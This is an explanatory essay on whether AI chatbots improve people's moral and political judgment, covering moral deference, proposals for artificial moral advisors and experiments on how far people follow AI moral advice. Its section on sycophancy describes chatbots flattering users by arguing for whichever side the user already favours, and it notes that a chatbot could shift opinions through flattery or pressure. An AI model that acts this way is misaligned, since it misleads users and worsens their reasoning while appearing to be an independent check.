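# Whether AI Assistance Improves Human Moral and Political Judgment

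## What counts as better moral and political judgment

People now ask AI systems what is right, how to vote and who is at fault in a quarrel. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. Philosophers discuss such help as a form of moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of people's moral motives, reasoning or conduct through education, drugs or technology. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have tested AI assistance in experiments, mostly since the early 2020s. Whether it works depends on what "better judgment" means, and researchers define that in several ways.

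Suppose a city's ballot includes a rent-control measure that would cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent. A voter who rents likes the idea but has not read the text, and she spends twenty minutes asking a chatbot about it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who did much the same before the US midterm elections, using AI to research their ballots and sometimes to choose a candidate.

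Afterwards she may be better informed. For example, she may know that the cap exempts new buildings and that landlords may reset the rent between tenants. She may also be persuaded, moving from leaning yes to a certain yes, or switching to no. Or she may be wiser, meaning that she weighs the considerations better than before. For example, she may notice that she was thinking only of her own lease, give some weight to people who will be looking for a flat in five years, and be able to say how large a drop in new building would change her mind.

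One of these changes can happen without the others. If the chatbot gave her ten true facts about landlords' repair costs and none about evictions, she would do better on a quiz but have a more one-sided view than before. She could grow more certain without learning anything, because the chatbot agreed with her. She could also become wiser and a little less sure of herself but still vote as she always meant to, and a survey that records only changes of opinion would not record the improvement.

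### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can use a quiz to test whether a voter is better informed about a rent measure, and they can measure persuasion by asking her twice to rate her support from 0 to 100. They have no comparable standard for judging whether her answer is wise. A biopsy can show whether a doctor's diagnosis was right, and the next day's weather can show whether a forecast was. But voting on the rent measure requires weighing the interests of present tenants against those of future ones, and two people who agree on every prediction about its effects can still vote differently.

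Some answers may still be better than others. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), a survey of the debate on moral advice, the philosopher Alison Hills notes that a person who thought no moral belief was true, or even better justified than another, ought to stop making moral judgments altogether. Some moral questions also attract almost no disagreement, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, the example in Howell (2012), *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*. Ballot measures rarely attract that much agreement. Most researchers therefore make a weaker assumption, that some ways of reaching a judgment are better than others even when nobody can say which judgment is right, and they look for signs of those better ways.

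### The substitutes, and what each misses

The most solid substitute is accuracy on the factual parts of a question, such as whether the cap covers new buildings. Accuracy scores are easy to collect and hard to dispute, but they don't show how the voter uses the facts or which facts the conversation left out.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If the voter is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the claims she holds with 80 percent confidence are true. A common way to score confidence is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability she gave to a claim and o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. If she is 90 percent sure that the cap covers new buildings and it does not, that claim gives her a score of 0.81, compared with 0.36 if she is 60 percent sure. The Brier score reflects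 knowledge as well as calibration, which is useful because someone can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything, by answering "50 percent" to every item on a quiz where half the claims are true. Both measures require knowing which claims were true, so they can't score moral confidence, since no outcome will show that 70 percent confidence in the fairness of a rent cap was too high.

Consistency can be tested without knowing which judgment is correct. A researcher describes the same policy to a voter twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as which party sponsors it. If the voter's verdict changes, something other than the policy's merits influenced it. However, a person who always sides with landlords passes this test, and someone has to decide beforehand which details don't matter. A voter who treats a property company differently from a widow letting one room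 may be inconsistent, or may have seen a real difference. Whether that difference matters is itself a moral question, and arguably one of the main ones in rent control.

Another approach is to vary the quality of an argument and check whether people respond to the difference. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) did this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* by attaching good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons to an AI system's moral recommendations. This method comes closer than any quiz to measuring how people weigh reasons. But researchers must first grade the reasons, which is easy when they are absurd and hard when thoughtful people disagree about them. A voter can also respond sensibly to each reason she hears and still go wrong because of reasons she never heard.

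Some researchers compare people's conclusions with those of a procedure they already trust, such as a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. If an AI conversation moves opinion in the same direction as a good deliberation, that is some evidence in the AI's favour. But any flaws in the procedure, including bias in how the briefing was written, also affect the comparison. The comparison also relies on group averages, and a chatbot could produce the same average through flattery or pressure without anyone having deliberated.

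Finally, a researcher can wait a few months and ask the voter whether she stands by her vote. This has the advantage of judging her by her own standards. But people tend to defend what they have already done, and someone who has been skillfully manipulated by a chatbot will be content with the result. Regret also depends on luck, since rents may climb for reasons unrelated to the measure, and she may then regret a vote that was sensible when she cast it.

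### Moral deference

Suppose the chatbot tells the voter only that the cap is unjust, and she believes it. This is moral deference, which means believing a moral claim because an advisor says so, not because one sees the reasons for it. Howell imagines a phone app called Google Morals that answers moral questions the way a map app answers questions about streets. Few people object to depending on a map app, but many, including Howell, feel that something is wrong with depending on Google Morals, even assuming that moral questions have objective answers and that some people know them.

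On Howell's account, whether the voter has deferred depends on what sustains her belief. If the chatbot's answer leads her to see for herself why the cap is unjust, she has taken advice rather than deferred. Howell also distinguishes several kinds of deference, which he finds more troubling the more basic the moral question she defers on. She might rely on the chatbot only for facts that bear on the moral question, such as whether a cap reduces building. He calls this empirical deference and sees little wrong with it. She might instead list her values and ask which vote fits them best. He calls this derivative deference and finds it somewhat worrying, more so if she can't tell how the chatbot weighed her values. Or she might ask what justice in housing consists of and adopt whatever value the chatbot gives her. This is foundational deference, which he finds most troubling.

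The case against deference starts from understanding. Hills treats understanding why something is right or wrong as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation, put it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do the last two in similar but not identical cases. A voter who has only the chatbot's verdict can repeat it, but she won't know how to judge a cap on shop rents on next year's ballot. Hills adds that actions done on someone's say-so lack a kind of moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

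Growth matters because moral judgment needs practice, and people who hand over their moral questions get less of it. Landes and colleagues cite the worry that relying on AI could even leave people less able to judge than they were before. They also cite the objection that a moral view taken from someone else is not authentically one's own. Howell explains the problem in terms of character. A person who accepts only on someone else's word that giving to the needy is right may feel no pull to do it, and the belief may be disconnected from the person's other thoughts and feelings. Hills is not fully convinced, because a gut intuition can be just as isolated, and trusting a reliable person may be the first step towards more coherent views.

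The case for deference is that a reliable advisor may be right more often than we are, and that our mistakes can hurt other people. The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. Hills retells a case from Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at spotting all but the crudest instances, while the women around him are good at it. Jones thinks he should take their word, and it is hard to see what he would gain by waiting until he could recognise the sexism himself. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, concedes that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but points out that ignoring reliable testimony doesn't produce understanding either.

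The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Howell thinks that in many cases people who need to defer should do so, and that the need shows a shortcoming in the person, not in the act of deferring. Hills accepts that people with poor judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. The main remaining issue, at least for AI, is reliability. Checking an advisor's track record on moral questions seems to require already knowing the answers, in which case there is no need to defer. Howell replies that one can check an advisor on questions one is competent to judge and then trust it on others, or rely on other people's word about it, as most of us do with scientists. Both replies have some force, but the first assumes that skill on easy questions carries over to hard ones, which would itself need to be checked for a chatbot.

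Landes and colleagues go further and argue that deference to a language model is especially inappropriate, because its answers come from statistical patterns in language and not from a concern for truth. This seems too quick, since people sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth either but can be checked. The problem with deferring to a chatbot is that its moral answers are hard to check. Paulina Sliwa, whose position Hills also reports, defends moral testimony in general but makes an exception for disputed questions, where one can't reasonably expect to find a reliable source. If she is right, deference is easiest to defend in cases like Peter's, where a person has a known blind spot and others clearly judge better, and hardest to defend on a contested ballot measure.

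People can also take a middle course between deferring to an advisor and working everything out alone. Landes and colleagues note that people can be moved partly by an advisor's reasons and partly by trust in the advisor. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* defends the view that people can gain moral understanding from others by working through a question together. A person who deferred and a person who understood may give the same answer to the original question, so researchers measuring the effects of AI advice should also test people on a new case without the advisor.

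### Motivated reasoning, sycophancy and automation bias

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already favours. The voter who wants the cap to pass may check a study against it line by line for flaws, but accept a study in its favour after reading only the headline. She may not realise she is doing this. More information does not necessarily help her, because it also gives her more evidence to pick from.

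Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts warrant. If a tenant types "rent control is obviously fair, right?", a sycophantic chatbot will argue that it is, but it will argue the opposite to a landlord who calls rent control unfair. This can worsen motivated reasoning, since users can come away feeling that an independent party has checked their view.

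Automation bias is the mistake of following a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. An example is the voter accepting the chatbot's incorrect account of the exemption for new buildings when the official voter guide, open on the table, has the correct one. Moral deference differs in that it concerns moral claims and can be reasonable when the advisor is reliable.

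### What people ask AI about politics

Voters like the one with the rent measure were a minority in 2026. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October found that 8 percent were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that group, 76 percent looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That 40 percent is roughly 3 percent of all adults.

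The numbers were higher in a late September poll of 2,140 adults, probably in part because it also counted people who only planned to use AI. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 21 percent had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 63 percent were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Fact-checking was the most common political use in that survey, at 24 percent, and about 8 percent said they used chatbots to gather material for winning an argument.

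Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, studied what people typed in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, rather than what they reported in surveys. About 3.9 percent of the conversations touched on politics, broadly defined to include benefits, courts and official forms. Of the political messages, 64.7 percent asked for information or an explanation, 13.0 percent asked for help with writing, 11.8 percent asked for work on a document, such as a summary or translation, and 9.4 percent expressed an opinion or argued. The conversations came from public datasets and are not a representative sample of users. An AI model sorted the messages by purpose and agreed with human coders on about 64 percent of a test set, so the shares for each purpose are rough.

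In Howell's terms, then, most political use looks like empirical deference, the kind he worries about least. In practice, it is harder to separate from the other kinds than the percentages suggest, because a chatbot that summarises the arguments over a rent cap has already chosen which considerations the voter sees. The voter may also have trouble checking the summary. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 46 percent of Americans expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, and 20 percent said it was easy to verify the accuracy of what it told them.

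## Proposals for artificial moral advisors

Philosophers were designing artificial moral advisors, AI systems meant to help a person decide what is morally right, years before chatbots could hold a long conversation. The designs grew out of a debate in the late 2000s about whether drugs or genetic interventions could make people morally better. The positions taken in that debate still shape what philosophers hope for and fear from AI.

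### Better motives or better reasoning

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu set out their position in a 2008 paper about weapons of mass destruction and restate it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They argue that human moral psychology developed in small groups whose tools could hurt only people nearby, whereas nuclear and biological weapons now let a few people kill millions. Cognitive enhancement, meaning the improvement of memory, attention or reasoning, would speed up the science that puts such weapons in more hands, and among billions of people somebody will want to use them. They therefore consider it dangerous to make people smarter without also making them more moral. Because they doubt that education will be enough, they also want research into genetic and other biological means of moral improvement.

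Much of Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on their claim that harming is easier than helping. The bioethicist John Harris calls this claim absurd in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He points to Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight carrying 290 people, and to vaccines, which take seconds to give and have saved millions. Persson and Savulescu answer that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, whereas most drivers will never get the chance to save as many. They seem right about this, but their remedy, moral enhancement, looks weaker. As Harris notes, if a handful of malevolent people can cause a catastrophe, a treatment that reduces malevolence without eliminating it leaves the danger in place, and it does nothing about incompetence. Persson and Savulescu reply that they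 called moral enhancement necessary but never claimed it was sufficient, and that they do not want to halt the science needed to produce it.

Thomas Douglas makes a more modest case in *Moral Enhancement* (2008). He counts a change as moral enhancement if one can reasonably expect it to leave a person with better motives overall. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, so he looks for emotions that would interfere with good motives on any plausible theory, and suggests aversion to a racial group and the impulse to violence. He then imagines two people who weaken such an emotion. Smith freely takes a pill, for good reasons and without side effects, while Jones reflects on her feelings and works to overcome them. Most people would agree that Jones has a reason to do this, and whatever gives her that reason, such as the benefit to others, seems to apply to Smith too.

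Harris doubts that emotions can be separated so neatly from beliefs. Racial prejudice, unlike a fear of spiders, usually includes factual claims about the group, and education can correct false claims. Strong aversion is also part of a decent character, and a pill that dulled it might dull our horror at torturers. Harris thinks the proven way to improve morals is to improve reasoning, through upbringing, schooling, wide reading and practice in imagining other people's position, perhaps with some general cognitive enhancement. But he grants that people often fail to do what they know to be right, and it isn't obvious that knowing more would change this.

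His other objection is that people must remain "free to fall", a phrase he takes from Milton, because nobody deserves credit for doing what they could not avoid. Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person already finds cruelty unthinkable, and we don't regard her as less free than someone who is occasionally cruel. That reply works well for Smith, who chose the pill, but less well for the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu defend the machine because it would spare victims and leave everyone else extensive freedom. Perhaps it would be worth having, but it would not make the would-be murderer a better person. Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), thinks Harris has shown only that altering emotions is sometimes wrong,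 though he concedes that the risk of altering them for the worse could be developed into a more troubling objection.

An AI advisor is closer to Harris's schooling than to Douglas's pill because it works through facts and arguments rather than by changing brain chemistry. For this reason, Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, expect it to be less risky and less controversial. But if people mainly lack altruism, as Persson and Savulescu believe, an advisor will help only those who already want to do right. Cognitive and moral improvement may not be fully separable, however. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that helping someone think better already involves cultivating certain moral goods.

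### One dilemma, four advisors

Lara and Deckers call a system "exhaustive" if it makes the moral decisions and people carry them out. Eric Dietrich defended an extreme version of this idea in 2001, arguing that humanity should make way for morally superior robots, but hardly anyone has adopted his position. An "auxiliary" system leaves the decision to the user. The four main proposals are all auxiliary, but they differ greatly in how much work they leave to the user.

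Suppose Ruth's father is 84 and lives alone. Years ago she promised never to put him in a care home. He has now fallen twice in a month and insists on staying where he is. Looking after him properly would mean giving up the job that supports her two children.

Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed the earliest of the four advisors in 2015. As Lara and Deckers describe it, the user picks values from a list and ranks them, while the system monitors the user's body and surroundings for anything known to impair judgment, such as lack of sleep, hunger, certain drugs, heat or noise. It then warns the user about these conditions and recommends actions that fit the ranking. Ruth might rank keeping promises first and her children's security second. At eleven at night, the system would warn her that she has slept only four hours and should not decide now. In the morning, it would recommend the arrangement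 that best kept the promise without making the children lose their home.

Savulescu developed the idea further with Alberto Giubilini in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), which starts from everyday failures, such as that of a shopper who cares about animals but has no time to find out which eggs are really free range. They model the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise like an average person. For Firth, a moral claim is a claim about how this observer would react. An important difference is that the artificial advisor takes its moral criteria from the user, so its advice is always conditional on the user's principles.

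Their advisor would first ask Ruth what she considers right in various situations and work out her principles from her answers. If her father shared his values with the system, it could include those too. It would then collect facts such as the risk of another fall, the cost of a live-in carer and the inspection records of nearby homes. From these it would estimate how each option would turn out and return a ranked list, which might put a weekday carer first and a care home third. If Ruth were a Catholic unsure what her faith required, she could choose a version that Catholic experts had set up.

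Lara and Deckers want the user to do the deliberating. Ruth would give their Socratic assistant her provisional answer and her reasons for it, and it would respond mostly with questions. If she says that a promise is a promise, it might ask what exactly she promised, and whether a flat with a warden counts as a care home. It could ask what evidence she has that her father would be unhappier in one, and whether she would hold a brother to the same promise. It would tell her what the main ethical theories imply about promises made before circumstances changed, and point out where her view departs sharply from common sense. It would also warn her when she was too tired to think clearly, a function borrowed from Savulescu and Maslen. The final decision would be Ruth's, and the assistant would help her carry it out. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, names the system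 SocrAI and adds virtual reality, which would help her imagine how the situation looks to her father.

In *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels replace the single questioner with a group. Developers would train each member on the texts of one wisdom tradition, so that a virtual Epictetus, a virtual Confucius and some modern thinkers could argue with Ruth and with one another. The virtual Confucius would probably begin with what a child owes a parent. The virtual Epictetus, a Stoic, would distinguish Ruth's own conduct, which she controls, from her father's decline, which she does not. A utilitarian would bring up the children. Ruth would get a growing transcript, which Volkman and Gabriels compare to a book she co-writes and edits, but no recommendation from the group as a whole. They think the components are feasible, and mention a project that trained the language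 model GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work and produced answers that Dennett experts often took for his own.

The value-tailored advisors would be more useful to Ruth if the hospital wanted an answer by noon. Lara admits that his assistant will appeal mainly to people who already believe in examining their lives, and Volkman and Gabriels acknowledge that theirs could make moral improvement harder.

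### Whose values go in

Designers of a moral advisor have to decide which values it will use. Lara and Deckers cite MIT's Moral Machine project, in which over two million people from more than two hundred countries judged how a driverless car should choose between victims. The participants' judgments varied significantly with cultural tradition, so a system that applied one moral code to everyone would conflict with the views of many users.

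Leaving the values to each user avoids this, but it also lets a psychopath get advice based on his own values. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that moral experts install basic filters, so that the advisor would never recommend, say, killing or stealing. They argue that an advisor can enforce such minimum rules without first settling what morality is, as liberal societies already do. They accept that the advisor would then be useless in the rare cases where killing is justified, but these cases may not be so rare. To filter out advice to kill, the experts would have to take some position on abortion, assisted dying and perhaps eating meat, which are among the questions people most want help with. They would be deciding these questions for all users, who wouldn't see them do it.

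The standard of impartial calm is disputed. Volkman and Gabriels point out that ideal observer theory convinces many philosophers but leaves many more unconvinced, and that anger at injustice helped drive the American civil rights movement, including Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat in 1955. Giubilini and Savulescu have a fair answer to part of this objection, since their advisor has no emotions but could still tell a user that anger is the right response.

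For most users, the danger is that an advisor will entrench their mistakes. Michał Klincewicz objected in 2016 that people may enter the wrong values and then become more consistently wrong. Volkman and Gabriels think this is overstated, because many people would act better if they were just better informed and more consistent. But they agree that tailoring an advisor to its users' values limits what it can do. Users gain little if it only serves the values they already hold, and if it steers them towards better ones, those who disagree must either obey it or carry on as before. That choice seems too stark, because an advisor can also give reasons, and Klincewicz himself wanted a system that would persuade users.

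Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to change how users think or act. Someone who enters utilitarian principles might learn that she should give half her income to charity. The shock could lead her to give more than she had planned, soften her principles, or drop utilitarianism. Philosophers call this back-and-forth adjustment of principles and particular judgments reflective equilibrium. The hope is reasonable, but in their own example the user settles on giving a third, and nothing in the design shows whether she reconsidered her principles or just adjusted her answers until she got a comfortable figure. Lara doubts that many users would revise their values once a supposedly reliable computer was basing its advice on them, and notes that Savulescu and Maslen themselves expected their system to encourage deference more than deep reflection.

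### Whether a questioner can be neutral

Lara's SocrAI would deal with the problem of values by taking no side on what is good. It would instead hold users to standards of procedure, such as getting the facts right, using words precisely and avoiding contradictions. The empathy exercise is also meant to fit this rule, because it asks Ruth to work out what her father thinks and feels without requiring her to care.

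Volkman and Gabriels reply that the real Socrates had a point of view, and that good moral judgment takes more than logic and neutral information. A clever adolescent can spot a contradiction without knowing what matters in life. Lara and Deckers's original list of functions also includes at least one rule that is not neutral. They want the assistant to object when a user justifies one action by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons whatever the consequences, and to ask for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. Many philosophers believe that no such criterion exists, and that a sensible person weighs several basic duties case by case. If they are right, Ruth, who feels bound by her promise and also worries about everyone's welfare, may be seeing her situation accurately. An assistant that kept asking her for a single overriding principle would be siding against these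 philosophers.

When an assistant chooses the next question, it also makes a judgment about what matters. If it asks about the promise first and the children last, it has already influenced the conversation. Volkman and Gabriels address this by offering voices that disagree and are openly partial. Someone still has to choose those voices, though, and Ruth may mostly consult the one that agrees with her. Complete neutrality looks unattainable in either design. Lara can still fairly claim that questions about facts and contradictions leave users more room to decide for themselves than a ranked list does.

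### Moral skill and how advice can improve people

The philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about moral deskilling applies to all these designs. She argued in 2015 that people become good at moral judgment through repeated practice in noticing what matters in a situation and interpreting it, so the skill fades if a machine does that work for them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare this with navigation, where Dahmani and Bohbot found in 2020 that habitual GPS use harmed people's spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Landes and colleagues add that losing map-reading may not matter if we gain something more useful, but that moral skill is valuable in itself. If Ruth makes her next hard decision without the advisor and does no better than if she had never used one, the advisor improved her earlier choices but not her judgment.

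None of these authors tested the prediction on users of a moral advisor, and it doesn't apply equally to everyone. The shopper in a hurry, who wouldn't have deliberated about eggs anyway, loses little by asking an app. Using a strong machine can also improve people's skills. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai themselves cite research by Shin and colleagues (2021), which found that professional Go players improved after watching how AI systems play. However, those players studied the machine's moves and could tell from the results of their games whether they had learned anything, while people rarely get such clear feedback on their moral decisions.

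Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that whether advice can morally enhance people depends on how they take it. They define moral enhancement much as Douglas does, as an improvement in a person's motives that makes her readier to do what she ought for its own sake. Advice enhances people, they argue, when it helps them see the reasons for themselves rather than defer, as when a friend points at the window instead of telling you that it is raining. They call a system meant to give this kind of help an inspiration machine, and one whose advice users are supposed to follow an authority machine.

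The wording of the advice does not determine which kind a system is. A question such as "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an order, and a statement can prompt a user to think if she treats it as a claim to test. Users of an inspiration machine must engage seriously with its output without simply accepting it. By this standard, the authors reject exhaustive systems and the two value-tailored advisors, and favour the Socratic advisor.

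Their verdict on the Socratic design may be too generous. Ruth could keep revising her answer until the assistant ran out of objections and then take its silence as approval, which would make the questioner an authority. She could also use Giubilini and Savulescu's ranked list as a reason to think harder. A larger problem is that Ruth may learn from the questions exactly why her promise binds her and still be no more willing to give up her weekends. Harris faced the same difficulty with education, and better dialogue doesn't remove it.

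### Advisors built on a user's own record

Language models have made another kind of tailoring possible. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Voinea and colleagues, 2024) proposes iSAGE, a digital ethical twin that developers would create by adapting a language model to one person, using texts about that person's ethical views and past decisions. Ruth would not have to rank any values. Her twin might use what she wrote to a friend when her grandmother went into a home, and what she later said she regretted, to show her which choice fits the person she has been and how her views have shifted.

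This could catch something that a ranked list misses, because people often describe their values inaccurately. But a record of past judgments includes past mistakes. If Ruth has always given in to whichever relative complained loudest, the twin may learn that as one of her values. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai criticise the earlier tailored advisors for encouraging users to defer to advice drawn from their own values, but praise iSAGE as a prompt to reflection. The difference must lie in how people use it, since a twin could just as easily give verdicts. Voinea also co-wrote the paper proposing iSAGE, so the praise is not independent.

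The 2026 paper *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an advisor that combines several language models and uses reflective equilibrium as a guide. This brings together Giubilini and Savulescu's goal and something like Volkman and Gabriels's group. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, also from 2026, reports the criticism that such systems assume stable, universal moral principles, when people's values change with experience and culture. On this view, the systems should help users reflect instead of giving rulings. The criticism applies more to a machine with one fixed code than to iSAGE, which is supposed to follow its user's changing views.

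*Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that claims that AI can improve people morally often assume that moral expertise exists and that a machine can have it, and that neither assumption has been scrutinized enough. The paper also cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that AI can let people act as if they were more intelligent without making them so. Similarly, a person with a good moral advisor could appear wise without being wise. The Socratic assistant depends least on the assumption of moral expertise, since it only needs to be good at finding weaknesses in arguments.

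In *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, Berber (2025) judges the proposals by whether they work, whether they respect autonomy and how they affect users' own moral skills. She concludes that no single type does well on all three, and recommends developing a variety of tools for different weaknesses. She knew of no AI tool made specifically for moral enhancement, although Lara and Deckers describe a simpler app from Santa Clara University that asks users to score an option for utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, and then suggests whether to reconsider it. Berber also argues that better reasoning must eventually lead to better conduct. By that test, an assistant that made a user better at arguing but no better at treating her father well would have failed. Lara, who defines enhancement as becoming more competent at deciding for oneself, could still call it a success.

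## Experiments in which people take moral advice from AI

Hardly anyone uses a purpose-built moral advisor, so researchers have mostly studied moral advice from ordinary chatbots. Some have tested how good the advice is, and others how much people follow it. Both findings are needed to judge whether the advice helps people, because advice that easily changes their minds helps them only if it is good.

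### How readers rate the advice

Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to Landes and colleagues, people rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of his columns, a weakness in the comparison that Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to remove in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

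The study used twenty letters that the newspaper printed after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that differences in style would not sway the raters. The raters were 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 members of the public, and none knew which advice came from the AI. Their ratings of usefulness on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly between GPT-4's replies and Appiah's. When raters saw both replies to a letter, they preferred GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The figure was 59.6 percent for the public, 55.5 percent for the ethics experts and 51.3 percent for the students, but only the public's preference differed significantly from 50 percent.

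A chatbot can write advice that people find about as useful as a respected philosopher's, but that doesn't make the advice right. People may rate advice highly because it is fluent or kind, or because they already agreed with it. Ratings can also depend heavily on what the advice recommends. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote both altruistic and selfish advice on the same everyday dilemmas, and readers rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 78.9 out of 100 on average and the selfish advice at 39.2. The altruistic advice may have been better, but readers could only judge that by their own moral views, so their ratings can't show that an advisor has better moral judgment than they do. An advisor who noticed something most people overlook might even get lower ratings.

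### Whether the advice is consistent

Someone who reads a single reply also can't tell whether the model would have given the opposite answer to a differently worded question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which Cheung and colleagues tested this in 2025. The models leaned towards doing nothing and towards answering "no". Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The models also showed these biases on real-life dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and again the human participants did not.

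A student might ask a chatbot, "Should I tell my roommate's parents that he has stopped going to class?" A model biased towards answering "no" would advise silence. If the student instead asked, "Should I keep it from them?", the same bias would favour telling them. Someone who saw only one of these replies might rate it highly. Such a bias also worries me more in a system with millions of users than in one friend, because different friends' biases partly cancel out.

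Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, list several other sceptical findings. For example, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. But Zhu and Lazar think the pessimism has gone too far, and they reanalyse one of its main sources, a benchmark called MoReBench. Chiu and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,000 dilemmas, each with a rubric in which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' answers typically covered only about 60 to 75 percent of the rubric.

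Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers had to list everything relevant, whereas the models had to write an answer, and a good answer leaves things out. When they asked three leading models to write rubrics, the models' rubrics covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

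This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but writing rubrics is a poor test of judgment, because weak models can do it about as well as strong ones. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2 percent of the philosophers' points, while the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6 percent. Yet LLaMA's open-ended answers scored only 53.5, against 71.9 for Gemini. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish listing considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer. A model could list every relevant point about the roommate and still tend to answer "no".

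### From trolleys to everyday choices

Early research on whether people follow moral advice from AI used trolley problems. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT on such dilemmas. The advice was inconsistent, but people's judgments moved towards whichever advice they read. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80 percent of participants said the advice had not influenced them.

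Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 younger and older adults in Japan for a moral judgment, then showed each of them a ChatGPT argument for the opposite view. About 32 percent reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37 percent in the footbridge dilemma. People who had been less confident in their judgment or had found the question harder were more likely to reverse it, but general trust in AI did not predict reversals. Every participant received a counterargument, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answer if simply asked again.

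Landes and colleagues ran three experiments with British participants. They used dilemmas that someone might plausibly bring to a chatbot, because few people will ever face a runaway trolley. In one dilemma, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice, and moved a slider between the selfish option (−50) and the altruistic one (+50). GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a fictitious philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 versus 51.1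 out of 100).

This result is weaker evidence of equal influence than it seems. The estimated effect of the label on people's response to the advice was about 2 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the study could have missed a 10-point difference. However, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between the persuasive effects of AI and human advisors in four dissertation studies.

The second study tested whether people discount an advisor that has performed badly. The 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems, then read its advice on the original dilemma and answered again. The researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be helpful to some participants and useless to others. For example, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants to a person who asked about lazy teammates.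 On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version at −33.4 on average and the helpful version at 38.0.

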